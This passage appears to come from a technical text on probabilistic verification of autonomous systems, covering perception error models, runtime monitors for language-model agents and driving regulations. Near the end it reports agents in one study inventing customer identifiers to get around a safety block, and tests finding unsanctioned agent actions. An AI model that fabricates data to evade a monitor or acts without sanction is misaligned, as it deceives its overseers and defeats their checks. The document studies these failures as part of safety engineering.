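The doorway example shows how much freedom each method leaves. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its probability of safe arrival minus w times its conflict probability. A conflict then counts as w missed deliveries, plus the one lost in the conflict itself.

| Weight w | Policy with the highest score |
|---|---|
| below 7 | once, once, once |
| 7 to 72 | twice, then once |
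| 72 to 1,296 | twice, then stop |
| above 1,296 | never go |

A designer who wants the fastest robot can set w to 5 and report a score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for "twice, then once". The score alone does not show that the conflict probability is 0.0134, or that one conflict has been counted as equal to five late deliveries of linen, a judgement ward staff would have views on. The same weight can also select different designs at different doorways. With w at 6, the robot looks once each time at this doorway, but at a doorway where somebody is present half the time, the weight selects "twice, then once". Halder and colleagues likewise object that weights depend on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

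Ranking conflicts above arrivals removes the need for an exchange rate between them. But if the ranking is applied exactly, the robot that never goes wins, because no gain in arrivals can make up for even a tiny risk of conflict. The designer therefore has to treat small conflict probabilities as equal. If all probabilities up to 0.005 count as equal, "twice, then once" wins. If the threshold is 0.015, looking once each time wins, with more than three times as many conflicts. In both cases the designer can truthfully tell the hospital that safety ranks first. The threshold acts as a cap on conflict probability, but it appears in a configuration file and not in the requirement.

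An open cap is easier to discuss, since 0.005 means one conflict in 200 deliveries, but a design scores no better in the optimisation for going below that figure. The random mixture raised safe arrivals from 0.901 to 0.908 by using up the rest of the allowance. In 10,000 deliveries, about 69 more arrive safely and about 10 more end in conflict. The cap also holds only on average. In the tenth of deliveries for which the robot looks once each time, the conflict probability is 0.0134, nearly three times the cap, and people at the doorway cannot tell when this is the case. A hospital that objects to this can require a fixed policy or apply the cap to every policy in the mixture.

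A designer who has already seen the front can also pick a cap just above the conflict probability of a favourite policy. The hospital can prevent that by fixing the cap first. Whichever method the designer used, the hospital can also ask for the neighbouring policies on the front. For the doorway, the model predicts that 10,000 deliveries under "twice, then once" would result in about 9,011 safe arrivals, 40 conflicts and 949 deliveries that do not get through. The neighbouring policy of looking once each time would add about 658 safe arrivals and 94 conflicts.

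## Estimating the model from data: neural perception and language-model agents

All the figures for the doorway depend on how often the sensor misses a person and how often it raises a false alarm. A real robot would probably get its readings from a camera and a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can calculate either rate from those parameters. Engineers therefore run the network on labelled data and count its mistakes. When a language model also makes the decisions, they can record whole runs and learn a Markov chain from them.

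### From counted mistakes to a Markov chain

The counts go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true state and a column for each possible reading. An invented one for the doorway could look like this:

| True state | Reads "person" | Reads "clear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| empty | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a miss rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Unlike overall accuracy, these rates do not depend on how many images of each kind are in the data. The network is right on 995 of the 1,100 images, or 90.5%, while a useless network that always outputs "clear" would be right on 90.9%.

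Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write the division as

α(s)(y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′)

where C(s, y) is the number of times the network returned reading y in state s, and the sum covers all readings y′. To join this to the rest of the system, let the controller g turn a reading y into a command g(y), and let the dynamics f turn the current state and that command into the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then the sum of α(s)(y) over all readings y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. With a person in the doorway, only the reading "clear" makes the robot go, so it moves to "conflict" with probability 0.05.

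The network no longer appears in the model, so its size does not affect PRISM or Storm. However, the model represents only the network's average behaviour in each state.

Calinescu and colleagues had already used confusion matrices in their 2024 work on synthesising controllers for systems with deep-learning perception. Their method also runs extra checks on each of the network's outputs and keeps separate error rates for outputs that pass and outputs that fail. The synthesised controller can then rely more on outputs that pass. At the doorway, it might proceed after a "clear" reading that passes the checks but take another reading after one that fails.

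### Separate models for bright and dark

A confusion matrix averages over everything the state leaves out, such as lighting. Watson and colleagues studied this with TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centreline. The researchers split the labelled images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The kind of mistake also changed. For a plane on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the dark matrix contains 499 correct estimates and 621 that report the same wrong heading.

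The team then built one Markov chain for each kind of lighting and combined them into sequences of two stretches, each 20 steps long. The table gives the highest probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline. In the first column of figures, the plane starts straight and on the centreline with probability at least 0.9, while in the second it only has to start near the centreline with at least that probability.

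| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| one matrix from all images | 0.307 | 0.462 |

From a good start, the model built from all images gives a probability that is ten times too high for a bright day and slightly more than half the correct value for darkness. It also resamples the lighting at every step, so it cannot represent a long period of darkness.

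The same thing can happen at the doorway. Suppose a fifth of the test images were taken at night, when the miss rate is 0.13, and the rest by day, when it is 0.03. The average is still 0.05. With up to three single looks, a delivery ends in conflict with probability 0.008 by day and 0.034 at night. A hospital that allows a conflict probability of up to 0.02 would accept the robot based on the average of 0.013, even though the probability at night is above the limit.

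The duration and order of the conditions may not be known in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a restriction on the starting state that still holds for every system that completes a stretch without an error. They prove that if, under this restriction, each kind of stretch causes an error with probability at most ε, then any k stretches in any order cause an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

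The paper's worked example has two states. A stretch causes an error with probability 0.2 from one and 0.1 from the other. Neither state may have a probability above 0.7, so ε is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17. The paper prints 0.15, which is too low. Ten stretches then cause an error with probability at most 0.84. The rule is safe but not tight, and over many stretches the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

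A second case study divides the data by track shape instead of lighting. A simulated racing car uses laser range readings, and the conditions are left turns, right turns and straight track. From a good start, the highest error probability is 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns. A designer who saw only an average over all track segments would not know that left turns need improvement.

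### When the second look repeats the first mistake

Splitting the data by lighting also shows why errors tend to cluster. In the invented day-and-night example, just over half of all misses happen at night, so a miss is evidence that it is dark. After one miss, the probability of missing on the next look is 0.08 instead of 0.05. For the policy of looking twice and then once, this raises the average conflict probability from 0.0040, when all errors were independent, to 0.0043. The average is still below the hospital's cap of 0.005, but the conflict probability at night is 0.012.

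Lighting explains only part of the problem, because a white coat against a white wall is hard to see even at noon. Suppose that if the first look misses somebody, the second also misses them with probability 0.5. A double look then ends in conflict with probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, ten times the earlier 0.0005. It still ends in safe passage with probability 0.648, which leaves a probability of 0.347 for waiting. The single look that follows adds 0.347 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0035 to the probability of conflict, for a total of 0.0085. This is well above the cap, although the miss rate for a single look is still exactly 0.05.

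The policy stays within the cap only if the chance of a repeated miss is just under 0.15 or lower. A standard confusion matrix does not measure this chance, because it counts images one at a time. Estimating it requires showing the network the same person twice, with the delay the robot would use, and counting how often a second miss follows a first.

Such a test needs many trials. A hundred trials with a person present produce about five first misses. Even if the second look catches the person all five times, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a repeated miss runs from 0 to 0.52, so the hospital could not exclude the bad case above. To bring the upper end below 0.15, the test needs at least 23 first misses with no repeats, which takes about 460 trials.

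The engineer can also move the robot a little between looks to change the background, or use a laser scanner, which may detect a coat that the camera misses. Either change could make the errors less alike, but only a paired test can show by how much.

### Intervals that cover a whole range of distances

The chance of a missed detection usually changes smoothly with distance, but a Markov model needs a finite number of states. Engineers therefore divide the distances into bins, such as 30 to 40 metres, and estimate one detection probability for each. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this estimate comes from a limited number of images, and that even a perfect estimate of a bin's average can be wrong at the bin's far end.

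To deal with both, their method first computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin. For 95% confidence in the final result with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence. The method then fits a smooth logistic regression curve to all the data, measures how much the curve rises or falls within each bin, and widens that bin's interval by that amount at both ends. The result is an interval MDP, which a model checker can combine with a model of the controller and the vehicle.

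In their synthetic test, a car brakes for a stationary obstacle, which it detects at distance x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This gives 0.82 at 20 metres, 0.5 at 35 and 0.18 at 50. An invented set of 2,000 images, spread evenly from 10 to 50 metres, illustrates the compromise in choosing a bin width. Its figures are approximate and apply to a bin near 35 metres.

| Bin width | Images per bin | Sampling error | Change within the bin | Total on each side |
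|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 500 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 m | 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 m | 25 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Cleaveland and colleagues started the car 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The full method's range of safety probabilities contained the observed probability at every bin width they tried, but without the second widening, the range contained it only for very small bins. Models that used single estimates instead of intervals gave similar results to those without the second widening, with even narrower ranges.

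The guarantee holds only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. This was easy to satisfy in the synthetic test because the true probability also followed a logistic curve. The team also tried the method with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator, and reports that the assumption largely held in both studies. It could fail if the detection probability dropped sharply over a metre or two, for instance where a lamp shines straight into the camera, because a smooth curve fitted to all distances would barely reflect the drop.

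Widening the intervals also does little to account for repeated mistakes. If the detection probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9 at every step, the model's probability of ten misses in a row is at most 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But a real detector that fails to recognise an unusual obstacle may miss it at all ten steps.

### Does the model fit the next ward?

A perception model describes the environment where its images were collected. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a step that estimates whether the model also fits a new environment. They first build an interval MDP from runs in the original environment and compute the lowest probability that a run is safe. Then they collect runs in the new environment, form a belief about the transition probabilities there, and calculate how much of that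 belief lies inside the model's intervals.

The original doorway test found 5 misses in 100 trials, which gave an interval of 0.016 to 0.113 for the miss rate and a conflict probability of at most 0.030 per delivery. Suppose the hospital tries the robot on a second ward and finds 4 misses in 50 trials. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before these trials, the chance that the second ward's rate lies inside the original interval is about 0.70. With 40 misses in 500 trials, the same proportion, the chance would be about 0.99.

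The claim for the second ward is therefore that the old model applies with probability 0.70 and that, if it does, a delivery ends in conflict with probability at most 0.030. If the old model does not apply, the claim gives no bound on the probability of conflict. The engineer can raise the 0.70 by widening the intervals, but this usually raises the 0.030 bound too.

The calculation also treats every mismatch alike. Miss rates of 0.12 and 0.5 both fall outside the interval, although a rate of 0.12 would hardly change the conflict probability. Even a sensor that misses almost nobody would count as a poor fit, because its miss rate is below 0.016. Fewer misses are always safer at the doorway, so it makes sense to check only the upper end of the interval there.

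Peper and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic vehicle that follows waypoints and on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received the true speed. They report that the validation step reliably separated environments like the original from changed ones. Both tasks are much simpler than navigating a hospital corridor.

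### Learning a chain from an agent's runs

When a language model chooses the actions, the engineer may have neither a fixed rule nor a confusion matrix from which to build the model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the whole Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to predict problems while the agent is working. The figures here come from the August 2026 version of the paper.

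In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few true-or-false conditions, such as "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "away too long". Each recorded moment becomes a list of their truth values, and each possible list is an abstract state. Three conditions give at most eight states. The expert removes combinations that cannot occur, as well as impossible moves between states, such as a car reaching its destination after it has collided.

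The program then counts moves between abstract states. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 31/184, or about 0.17.

Some possible moves will never appear in the recordings, and a count of zero would make them impossible in the model. Smoothing prevents this by adding one to the count of every allowed move:

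(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from state i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves allowed there. If a state has four allowed moves and 184 recorded moves, an allowed move that was never recorded gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.005. In a state with the same four allowed moves but only two recorded moves, it gets 1/6. Smoothing can therefore reveal a risk that the recordings missed, but it can also produce a large estimated risk from very little data.

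How many runs are enough? Wang and colleagues use a published bound under which the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. Every state i needs at least

(1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (m − 2ε/3)²]

recorded moves. In this formula, δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest distance between ½ and any of the observed proportions nᵢⱼ/nᵢ. The number B measures how strongly small errors in single steps grow into errors over a whole run. With eight states, B = 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a state with two equally frequent moves needs 343 recorded moves.

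For the household agent, the bound required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In a driving system, the car nearly always stays in the same abstract state from one step to the next, so B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸ and the bound required an impractical number of runs. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped smoothing for driving and used a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being monitored and requires 185 to 1,016 runs.

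The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task. Their stated aim was to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains. The lowest figure, 185, comes from Hoeffding's bound for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. With 30 runs, the same bound gives an error of 0.25, so if the reported probability is 0.6, the true value could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85.

### Predictions during a run

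While the agent works, the monitor finds the current abstract state and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the language model's prompt, though the agent can still ignore it. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the dangerous move.

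Some rules have deadlines. For example, a car must move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. For these rules, the program adds a countdown to the state. At ten steps a second, the countdown starts at 100, and the car breaks the rule if the countdown runs out before it moves.

As with a robot that makes deliveries forever, the chain needs a time limit or a way for a run to end safely. Otherwise, the alarm may never stop.

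Even a perfect prediction produces false alarms. At the doorway, a delivery with up to three single looks starts with a 0.967 probability of arriving safely. This drops to 0.914 after one wait and 0.72 after two. With θ = 0.9, the alarm goes off after the second wait, which happens in about 7% of deliveries. Most of these alarms are false, since 72% of the deliveries with an alarm still arrive safely, but only about 5% of safe deliveries trigger one. Both figures could be called the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues report the second, the share of safe runs with an alarm.

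The driving tests used the simulator for Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The table shows the average number of seconds between the alarm and the violation that followed.

| Rule at risk | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop at yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop at red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
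| no collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| stop at red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| stop at red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| no collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe runs with an alarm | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which every safe run also triggered an alarm, so it doesn't show that the monitor can tell unsafe runs from safe ones. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and four of the seven scenarios still had a useful warning of more than six seconds. In the other three the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one case the lead was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. The safe runs covered only six scenarios, too few to expect a false-alarm rate of zero on the road.

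Wang and colleagues also compare their monitor with REDriver, which raises an alarm when an STL margin becomes small. At its lowest threshold, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding one threshold for both speeds and distances, which is the same problem as comparing metres with seconds. A probability avoids this problem because it has no units. However, the two monitors were not set to the same false-alarm rate, so the comparison cannot show which one gives more useful warnings.

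### Less unsafe behaviour, fewer finished tasks

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model already old by 2026, on simulated tasks. The monitor either stopped the agent or prompted it to reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
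| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 prevented 2.6 unsafe outcomes per hundred tasks but reduced completions by almost ten per hundred. Prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and kept 80.4% of the original completions. It did better on both measures than stopping at θ = 0.5, so it dominates that setting in the sense used for the doorway policies.

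Relative figures like these are easy to misread. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* states that the monitor kept the completion rate at 80.4%, but the agent completed only 47.74% of its tasks. Even with unsafe behaviour cut by 65.4%, the agent still behaved unsafely on one task in seven, a rate few households would accept from a robot that uses the stove.

### Checking a language model's choices state by state

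An engineer who already has a model of the environment does not need to learn a Markov chain from recorded runs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that starts from an MDP. For each state it reaches, the tool describes the state in a text prompt, reads an action from the language model's answer, and adds the states that action can lead to. When no new states appear, every reachable state has a chosen action, so the result is a Markov chain, which Storm can analyse exactly.

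One test was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. The agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task.

The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of exactly 0. It could reach only four states, with ten transitions between them. These counts match an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes. It never falls in, but it never reaches the goal either. Like the delivery robot that stays in the corridor, it meets a safety requirement by doing nothing useful. A second query, for the probability of reaching the goal, would have revealed this.

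All the language models were small enough to run on one computer, so the scores don't show what larger models in 2026 can do. The method's own limits matter more. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but the tool fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The exact result therefore applies only to one seed, one prompt wording and one way of reading the answer. An agent deployed with random sampling follows a different policy, which the tool could analyse only if it had the probabilities of the possible answers.

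The agent also has to decide from the current state alone. Most language-model agents keep a history of their actions, and each different history would count as a new state. Speed is also a problem. One model that reasons at length before answering took over four hours on Frozen Lake's 17 states and timed out after five hours on a simple stock-market task.

Little other work takes a probabilistic approach to agent safety. Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only ProbGuard does. The survey rates the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low", its lowest grade, because it comes from a single study in narrow domains. The count of probabilistic studies is probably slightly too low, since a later check found ten eligible studies that the survey's original search had missed, including AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent is running. Even so, most researchers in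 the field check agents with yes-or-no rules, although the agents behave differently from run to run.

### Testing what the models take for granted

In a learned chain, the next step depends only on the current abstract state. An engineer can test whether the robot behaves this way by splitting the transition counts according to what happened before. Suppose a household robot leaves the kitchen in 20 of the 200 cases when the stove is on. It leaves in 2 of 100 cases when it has just switched the stove on, and in 18 of 100 when it has just returned from an errand. The chain uses a probability of 0.10 in both cases. Adding the condition "just returned" to the state fixes this error, but collecting more runs does not. Wang and colleagues warn that their sampling bound does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

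The time the chain spends in a state is also worth checking against the recorded times. In the driving models, the car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 0.999 per step. At exactly 0.999, it leaves within the next second with a probability of about 1%, however long it has been there. A car braking for a red light stops after a fairly predictable time, so a histogram of the recorded times would look quite different from the chain's.

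The data also have to resemble real use. The driving scenarios came from a program designed to produce traffic violations. In one of them, a difficult left turn, the learned chain gives a slow car with nothing ahead of it a 47% risk of collision. That may be right for the test scenario, but it cannot be the risk of an ordinary left turn. Wang and colleagues call their risk figures well calibrated. Confirming this for real traffic would require collecting many moments with a predicted risk of about 47% and checking whether about 47% of them led to a collision.

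Pooling can mislead with agents, as it does with lighting. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI agents found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, but the runs came from different models, so it is not the probability that any one of them will act this way. If two models had each been run 61 times and one had produced all ten cases, its rate would have been 16% and the other's would have been zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 6%. The pooled rate would also change if the testers ran one model more often, even if neither model behaved differently. Estimating the probability for a particular agent requires counts for that agent on tasks like the ones it will do.

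Finally, the agent must still behave as it did when the data were collected, and the monitor itself can change that behaviour. Wang and colleagues learned their chains from runs without warnings, so the chains don't cover what the agent does after a warning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an extreme case from one study of customer-service agents. Blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, partly because the agents made up customer identifiers to get around the block. An engineer should therefore record new runs with the monitor switched on and relearn the chain from them.

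A software update can change the agent as well. After each update, the engineer can repeat some of the old tasks and compare the counts, much as Peper and colleagues compare two environments. Thirty runs are too few for this comparison. If the update doubled the rate of unsafe runs from 10% to 20%, the engineer would expect about six unsafe runs instead of three, but an unchanged agent would produce six or more about 7% of the time.

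## Setting the threshold and judging a claim of verification

The hospital can derive its cap of 0.005 on conflicts per delivery from the injury rate it tolerates. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, or 7,300 a year, and one conflict in a thousand injures somebody. If the hospital tolerates one injury in 25 years, or 0.04 a year, it can accept 40 conflicts a year. That is 0.0055 per delivery, which rounds down to the cap.

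The assumption that one conflict in a thousand injures somebody is the least reliable part of this calculation. If the rate were one in a hundred, the same cap would allow an injury every 2.7 years. The cap also depends on the number of deliveries. If a second robot doubled that number, the hospital would have to halve the cap to keep to one injury in 25 years.

### Failure rates and human comparisons

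Many industries take their thresholds from safety integrity levels. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that these levels specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie many technical standards. In IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ times an hour at level 1. Each further level is ten times stricter, down to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. A probabilistic model checker can then determine whether a design meets its level. In one study that Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite, analysts checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of each violation.

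A safety integrity level applies to one function, such as stopping on command, and its failure rates cover equipment that breaks, not a working camera that cannot pick out a white coat. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards without a fault, such as a missed detection. A robot whose brake circuit meets level 3 could still drive into somebody it never detected. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

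Another approach is to require the machine to be at least as safe as a person doing the same job, but this doesn't specify which person. Suppose nine drivers in ten have one accident per million hours and the tenth has eleven, so the average is two. An automated car with 1.5 accidents per million hours is safer than the average but more dangerous than 90% of drivers.

An average injury rate can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose porters injure one in 10,000 of the people they pass, and this rate is the same for everyone. A robot injures 0.5 in 10,000 people on foot and 8 in 10,000 wheelchair users, who make up a twentieth of the people it passes. Its overall rate is about 0.9 in 10,000, which is lower than the porters' rate, but wheelchair users are eight times as likely to be injured by the robot as by a porter.

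### Numbers and descriptions in the law

The rules for automated driving rely mainly on descriptions. Besides the EU regulation, the main examples are the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the new UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026).

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Overall level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, amended in March 2026 | a description, with an indicative number in a footnote |
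| UK Automated Vehicles Act | passed in May 2024, with details left to further rules | a description |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | adopted in June 2026 | a description |

Under the EU regulation, a vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology. The suggested criterion, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 500 million kilometres at 50 km/h. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

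The regulation's firmer numbers apply to particular scenarios. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. One recording is enough to show whether a car broke this rule, whereas no single recording can settle whether a fleet meets 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

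The scenario rules also account for what the sensors can detect. When driving in town at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A manufacturer may use other parameters but must document its assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

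The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the March amendment, did not change the footnote but added stricter rules for automated valet parking. At speeds up to 30 km/h, a parking vehicle must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing the parking tests.

The UK Act requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The UN standard similarly requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*.

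The UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026 under two international agreements, and only the older one obliges countries to recognise each other's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at roughly a month, but the secretary is the better authority.

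A description has to become a number or a set of scenarios before anyone can verify a vehicle against it. Draft wording for the UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves this step to the manufacturer, who should explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would achieve. The manufacturer may compare the system with a reference driver, judge the system's behaviour directly, or combine methods, and the draft favours no single approach. The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on audited safety management, a safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Such rules suit a technology that is still changing, but they also mean that two manufacturers can both claim to match a careful driver after comparing their systems with different drivers.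 An assessor should therefore examine the criterion before the results.

### Dividing a rate among the parts

Take the limit of one accident per million hours from Leahy and colleagues, and suppose that a dangerous failure in the sensors, the controller or the actuators causes an accident. The rates then add up, and one possible split is

| Part | Allowed dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
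| sensors | 0.5 |
| controller | 0.3 |
| actuators | 0.2 |
| whole vehicle | 1.0 |

In this example, the camera and the laser scanner each fail once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times per million hours, so neither is good enough alone. But the vehicle can drive safely on either one, and a check at the end of every hour takes it off the road if one has failed. An accident then requires both to fail within the same hour. If they fail independently, the probability of that in any given hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 0.01 per million hours, which is a fiftieth of the sensors' allowance.

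Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as a loose connector in their shared power supply. These shared failures alone occur once per million hours, which is twice the sensors' allowance and brings the whole vehicle to about 1.5 accidents per million hours. To stay within the allowance, shared causes may account for no more than about one failure in 200. Halving the rate at which each sensor fails independently would make almost no difference, because independent failures contribute so little.

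A design review can find a shared connector, but shared errors in perception, such as two sensors that both miss a white coat, are harder to find and need paired tests. Leahy and colleagues warn that this way of dividing a requirement will have to change for systems that interpret their surroundings and plan for themselves. Researchers still need ways to show that the requirements for the parts are correct and complete.

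### What accident-free hours can show

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a vehicle with exactly that rate must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

e^(−T/1,000,000) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 million hours

A single car would have to drive day and night for 342 years. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need a little over eight years. One accident during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two would raise it to 6.3 million.

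Good systems often fail this test. A car with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an accident. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four.

The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is ten times stricter and requires about 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme limits most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year each. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

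These calculations also assume that the test hours resemble the hours the claim covers. Three million hours of driving on dry motorways in daylight do not support a claim about driving in rain. Strictly speaking, any software update that could affect safety restarts the count, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for eight years.

### Evidence that shortens the test

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of hours if the team states how much it trusts that evidence. Suppose a new car is closely based on one with an excellent record. The engineers are 90% sure that the record carries over, in which case the accident rate is 0.1 per million hours. Otherwise they expect a rate of 2 per million. Each accident-free hour makes the higher rate less likely, and after about 390,000 such hours its probability has fallen from 10% to 5%.

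That is about an eighth of three million hours, but the reduction comes from the engineers starting out 90% sure. If they had been 50% sure, they would have needed 1.55 million hours. With 90% but a bad case of 1.1 instead of 2, they would have needed about 750,000 hours, because a rate just above the limit is harder to rule out. The result is also a different kind of claim, a 95% degree of belief that depends on the starting belief, and a regulator who doesn't share that starting belief has no reason to accept it.

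A model can split a rare event into steps that are easier to measure. Suppose a test fleet has 5 near misses in 20,000 hours on the road, and a simulator replays 3,000 varied near misses without an accident. With 97.5% confidence in each figure, near misses happen at most 0.58 times per thousand hours and lead to an accident at most 1.2 times in a thousand. Multiplying these two limits gives at most 0.72 accidents per million hours, with at least 95% confidence overall.

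This argument assumes that the simulated near misses resemble real ones, and that every accident begins as an event the fleet would record as a near miss. But a car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake or swerve. If the fleet uses hard braking to identify near misses, it will count cases where the car detected the danger late but leave out those where the car never detected it.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes combining consistent evidence from different methods, such as formal verification and testing. Agreement between methods adds the most confidence when they could have been wrong in different ways. If a proof and a simulation both use last month's map of the hospital, both will treat a corridor that has since closed as open.

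### Six questions for an assessor

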